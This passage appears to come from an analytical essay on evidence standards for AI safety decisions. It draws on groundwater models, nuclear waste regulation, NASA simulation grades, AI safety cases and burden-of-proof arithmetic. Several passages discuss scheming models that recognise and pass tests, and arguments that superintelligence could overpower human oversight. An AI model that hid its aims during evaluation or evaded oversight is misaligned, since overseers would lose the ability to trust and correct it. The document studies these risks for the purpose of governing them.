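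Scientists can *confirm* a model, which means making it more probable by finding that its predictions hold. Confirmation comes in degrees, and varied observations count for more than repeated similar ones. Confirmation can still mislead. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models that researchers checked years later against what had happened. None had predicted accurately, either because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions had changed unexpectedly.

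Other specialists use these words differently. *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) argues that engineers can verify with high confidence that a program solves its equations correctly, and that the main difficulty is showing that the equations describe the world. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) found that some modellers called validation essential and others called it impossible. Much of this dispute is about vocabulary. Oreskes and colleagues' logical point is sound, but it applies to every scientific claim about nature, including those that people safely rely on every day. It rules out certainty but doesn't show how much confirmation is enough.

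How strongly a test result supports an explanation depends on what the rival explanations predict. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is scheming. If a schemer would pass a test only half the time and an honest model would always pass, a pass reduces the chance to about 5 per cent. If a schemer would pass 99 per cent of the time, a pass reduces it only to 9.9 per cent. Repeating the second test would help little, because a schemer that recognised it as a test once would probably do so again.

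### How regulators decide without proof

American law on nuclear waste acknowledges that proof is impossible. In 1992 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to match its rules for a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, to standards that the Environmental Protection Agency would write. Those standards had to limit the radiation dose to any individual, according to the commission's *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Proposed Geologic Repository* (2001).

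The Commission would have to find a "reasonable expectation" that the repository would comply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 63.304 Reasonable expectation* defines this as being satisfied, on the full record, that compliance will be achieved. It lists four characteristics:

- The standard requires "less than absolute proof", because nobody can obtain such proof about the distant future.
- It allows for the greater uncertainty of long-term projections.
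- Analysts may not leave out an important quantity just because it is hard to measure precisely.
- They should consider the full range of defensible values, and not only the most extreme ones.

Congress stopped funding the project in 2011, before the Commission had decided whether to license it, so the standard was never fully tested there.

The third characteristic would be valuable for AI because a developer could not omit a model's propensities from a risk assessment just because they are harder to measure than its capabilities. The fourth would be hard to apply, because people disagree about whether scheming is a defensible possibility or an extreme one. The Commission also had two advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It had a numerical limit on the dose, and its applicant could calculate that dose from established laws of radioactive decay and groundwater flow.

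Engineers also grade the computer simulations on which such decisions rely. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grades them from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4, according to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide from the software company Validas. A simulation reaches level 4 for validation only if all its outputs compare well with data from the real system across its full operation. By that definition, no simulation of an AI system in the critical regime could reach level 4 in advance. NASA (2025) has added guidance on AI models to the accompanying handbook.

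Hills, Witkowski and colleagues explain in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model* that Sandia National Laboratories uses a similar scale, mainly for nuclear weapons simulations. Assessors give separate scores for things such as the physics in the model, the correctness of the code and the comparison with experiments. The lowest score means that the modellers relied on individual judgement, and the highest means that independent reviewers examined essentially everything.

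NASA (2010) stressed that its scale measures how rigorously people did the work that affects a simulation's credibility, not the credibility itself. A rigorous simulation can still omit the mechanism that matters. Whether a grade is high enough also depends on how the simulation will be used, since a grade that suits an early design might be far too low for a crewed launch.

### Safety cases for AI

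A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Several British industries require or use them. Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI. They ask developers to argue that the chance of catastrophe during a set period of use is below a limit, such as 0.1 per cent. The developer lists the outcomes it must prevent, then argues that neither the parts of the system nor their interactions would cause those outcomes.

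A developer can make four main kinds of argument that a model is safe: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, it would choose not to, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first two depend mostly on the model's capability, which developers can test by having experts try to make it succeed at harmful tasks. The claim that a capable model would choose not to cause harm is a prediction about the critical regime, and Clymer and colleagues think that justifying it will probably require fundamental research advances. Relying on AI advisers requires the same prediction about the advisers.

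A risk limit that is acceptable for one deployment may be too high across many. If 100 deployments each carried an independent 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10 per cent. Clymer and colleagues recommend stricter limits for worse outcomes.

Another known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them want to reach a particular conclusion. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed, the official review proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a risk case to oppose the developer's safety case. That would help with dangers that somebody can imagine. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and were designed for mature technologies, so they could create a false sense of safety.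 There are also no historical data from which to estimate the probability of loss of control.

### Four regimes of knowledge

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that whoever approves an AI system should also have to show that they understand the argument for its safety. They would have to explain the argument in their own words, predict how it would change if the system changed, and record what they do not understand and whether it matters.

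Barrett and colleagues sort decisions into four states of knowledge, which they call "regimes", according to whether the system exists, whether anyone can observe it, and whether anyone can test it.

| State of knowledge | What counts as evidence | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists and people can test it directly | Measurements, tests and experience of that system | Check the answer against the system |
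| It exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively | Tests within a limited range, similar systems, and mature theories for extrapolating beyond the range | Check part of the answer and state the remaining doubt |
| It does not exist yet, but is of a known kind | Earlier systems, tests of components, mature theory and established engineering practice | Ask whether the argument is reasonable in the light of precedent and theory |
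| It is unprecedented | Analogies, records of comparable transitions, and theoretical arguments | Have other experts review the reasoning and how people came to agree on it |

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, an imaginary company that wanted an AI agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. Google DeepMind had already published a safety case for the claim that its Gemini 2.5 model could not cause severe harm by scheming. That safety case covered use inside Google, and Barrett and colleagues took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion of damage. RobotCorp could accept no more than $10 million. They found that they could not justify deploying the agent as first planned, so they added safeguards and instead considered whether RobotCorp should invest in developing those safeguards and gathering evidence. The result belongs in the third row, where licensing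 authorities routinely make decisions about new designs.

Their other test case was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they divide into four claims: current techniques can produce superintelligence, it would not share human aims, it could overpower human oversight, and the first fatal failure would leave no chance to try again. The evidence includes measurements of AI progress and experiments in which small agents learned the wrong goal, but the conclusion concerns a system with no predecessors and no mature theory. Nobody can check the answer or the argument against experience, so the case falls in the fourth row. Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could dismiss every serious objection to the argument.

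The argument is cause for concern even if it is unproven. Someone who was 80 per cent confident of each of its four claims, given the ones before it, would put the chance of catastrophe at about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). That is far from the certainty in the book's title, but it would be an extraordinary risk to take. The case for the book's proposed treaty also depends on two further claims, which the book argues for less fully: that a treaty is the best way to avoid catastrophe, and that governments must act now.

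The classification is useful because it prevents people from demanding measurements that cannot exist, or from treating an analogy as a measurement. It does not settle the main dispute, which is whether the next AI model has precedents. Someone who thinks that AI develops continuously will see many predecessors of the same kind. Someone persuaded by the critical-try argument will see the first model with a real chance of takeover as unprecedented, however closely it resembles the one before. The trial was also small, with four people working for 12 weeks, and they designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not try them out.

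### Deciding who bears the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence does not settle a question. In a criminal trial the defendant goes free, and in most countries a new drug stays off the market. For AI, where the burden falls should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let p₁ be the chance of catastrophe if a developer proceeds now, and p₂ the chance if it waits. C is the cost of the catastrophe and D is everything lost through the delay. The expected cost of proceeding is p₁C and the expected cost of waiting is D + p₂C. Proceeding is better if p₁C is less than D + p₂C, which rearranges to

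p₁ − p₂ < D / C

The left side is how much risk waiting would remove. The table gives the largest value that would still justify proceeding, using lives as a crude common unit. The last column counts 100 future people for each person now alive.

| Cost of the delay | Catastrophe kills 10 million | Catastrophe kills 8 billion | Extinction, counted as 800 billion lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lives | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 80 million |
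| 1 million lives | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

How much evidence is enough depends on the decision. If a delay would cause a million deaths, a developer could reasonably accept a 1 in 100 risk of the smallest catastrophe in the table, but not the same risk of either larger one.

The answer also depends on how much waiting would reduce the risk. For the middle column and a delay that results in a million deaths, the concerned group of forecasters, who put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, should wait if that would remove more than about one part in 1,600 of that risk. The sceptical group, who put the risk at 0.12 per cent, should wait only if that would remove more than about a tenth of it. If waiting would produce no better evidence or safeguards, neither group should wait.

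Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that those who want to proceed should bear the whole burden of proof. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. Societies already impose strict precautions on nuclear power and other industries for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would cause millions of times fewer deaths. Extinction would also be permanent, while governments could later lift a ban on superintelligence that proved unnecessary. Tens of thousands of people have signed a 2025 statement calling for such a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and strong public support for doing so.

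Developers also control most of the evidence and profit from a favourable reading of it. *We have no science of safe AI* (Janků, Reddel and colleagues) argues that the standard of evidence should rise with what a system can do, even if its owner intends a harmless use. For example, a drone built for family photographs needs military-level scrutiny if it can also carry a heavy payload.

Opponents can reply that nobody can meet a demand for proof. If verification is impossible for a groundwater model, it is impossible for a superintelligence, and requiring it amounts to a permanent ban. Even a requirement for consensus could give a determined minority a veto. The prediction of catastrophe is also untestable, so demanding proof from only one side seems arbitrary. A long halt might also delay a cure for cancer or cheap fusion power by years, a loss that Barrett and colleagues include in their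 analysis. Some of the evidence developers need may come only from building and cautiously using more capable systems.

The most serious objection is that waiting can increase the risk. Suppose a careful developer faces a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe if it proceeds, but if it waits, a careless rival will build the same system six months later with a 5 per cent risk. Then p₁ − p₂ is negative, and the careful developer should proceed however bad the catastrophe would be. Scher and colleagues accept much of this objection. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want an international agreement with inspections. They also admit that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

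The objection to requiring absolute proof is convincing, but it only supports a standard closer to reasonable expectation. It does not justify shifting the burden of proof to the people who would be harmed. It is also reasonable to treat the two untestable predictions differently, because only one of the mistakes can be corrected. The argument about careless rivals is a reason to hold every developer to the same standard. Until governments can do that, it remains a real reason for a careful developer to go ahead, although any developer can believe it is the careful one.

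### Grades of evidence

No regulator has adopted a scale that links evidence about an AI system's behaviour to the power people may give it. The scale below ranks such evidence from weakest to strongest. METR relied mainly on evidence of inability in its review of Anthropic's risk report. This kind of evidence ranks fairly high, but it stops being valid as models improve. Nobody yet has evidence of either of the two strongest grades for behaviour in the critical regime.

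| Grade | Evidence | What it would license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert opinion with no test that could have refuted it | Research on isolated systems |
| 2 | Many clean tests that the model may have recognised | Uses in which any failure would be small and easy to undo |
| 3 | A clean record in real use, together with varied audits unlike the model's training | More use of the same kind, with the same access |
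| 4 | Registered predictions that beat a simple baseline for several successive models, checked by outsiders | Small increases in access that people can take back |
| 5 | Determined attempts by outside experts showing, with a clear margin, that the model could not defeat its safeguards | Wide use of a model with uncertain propensities, until the margin runs out |
| 6 | A known internal mechanism that has correctly predicted behaviour in new conditions, in several models and after further training | Greater powers, if people could still reliably take them back |
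| 7 | An independently established theory whose range of validity includes the critical regime, with no defensible rival that predicts catastrophe | Power that people could not take back, if the remaining risk satisfied the rule for proceeding |
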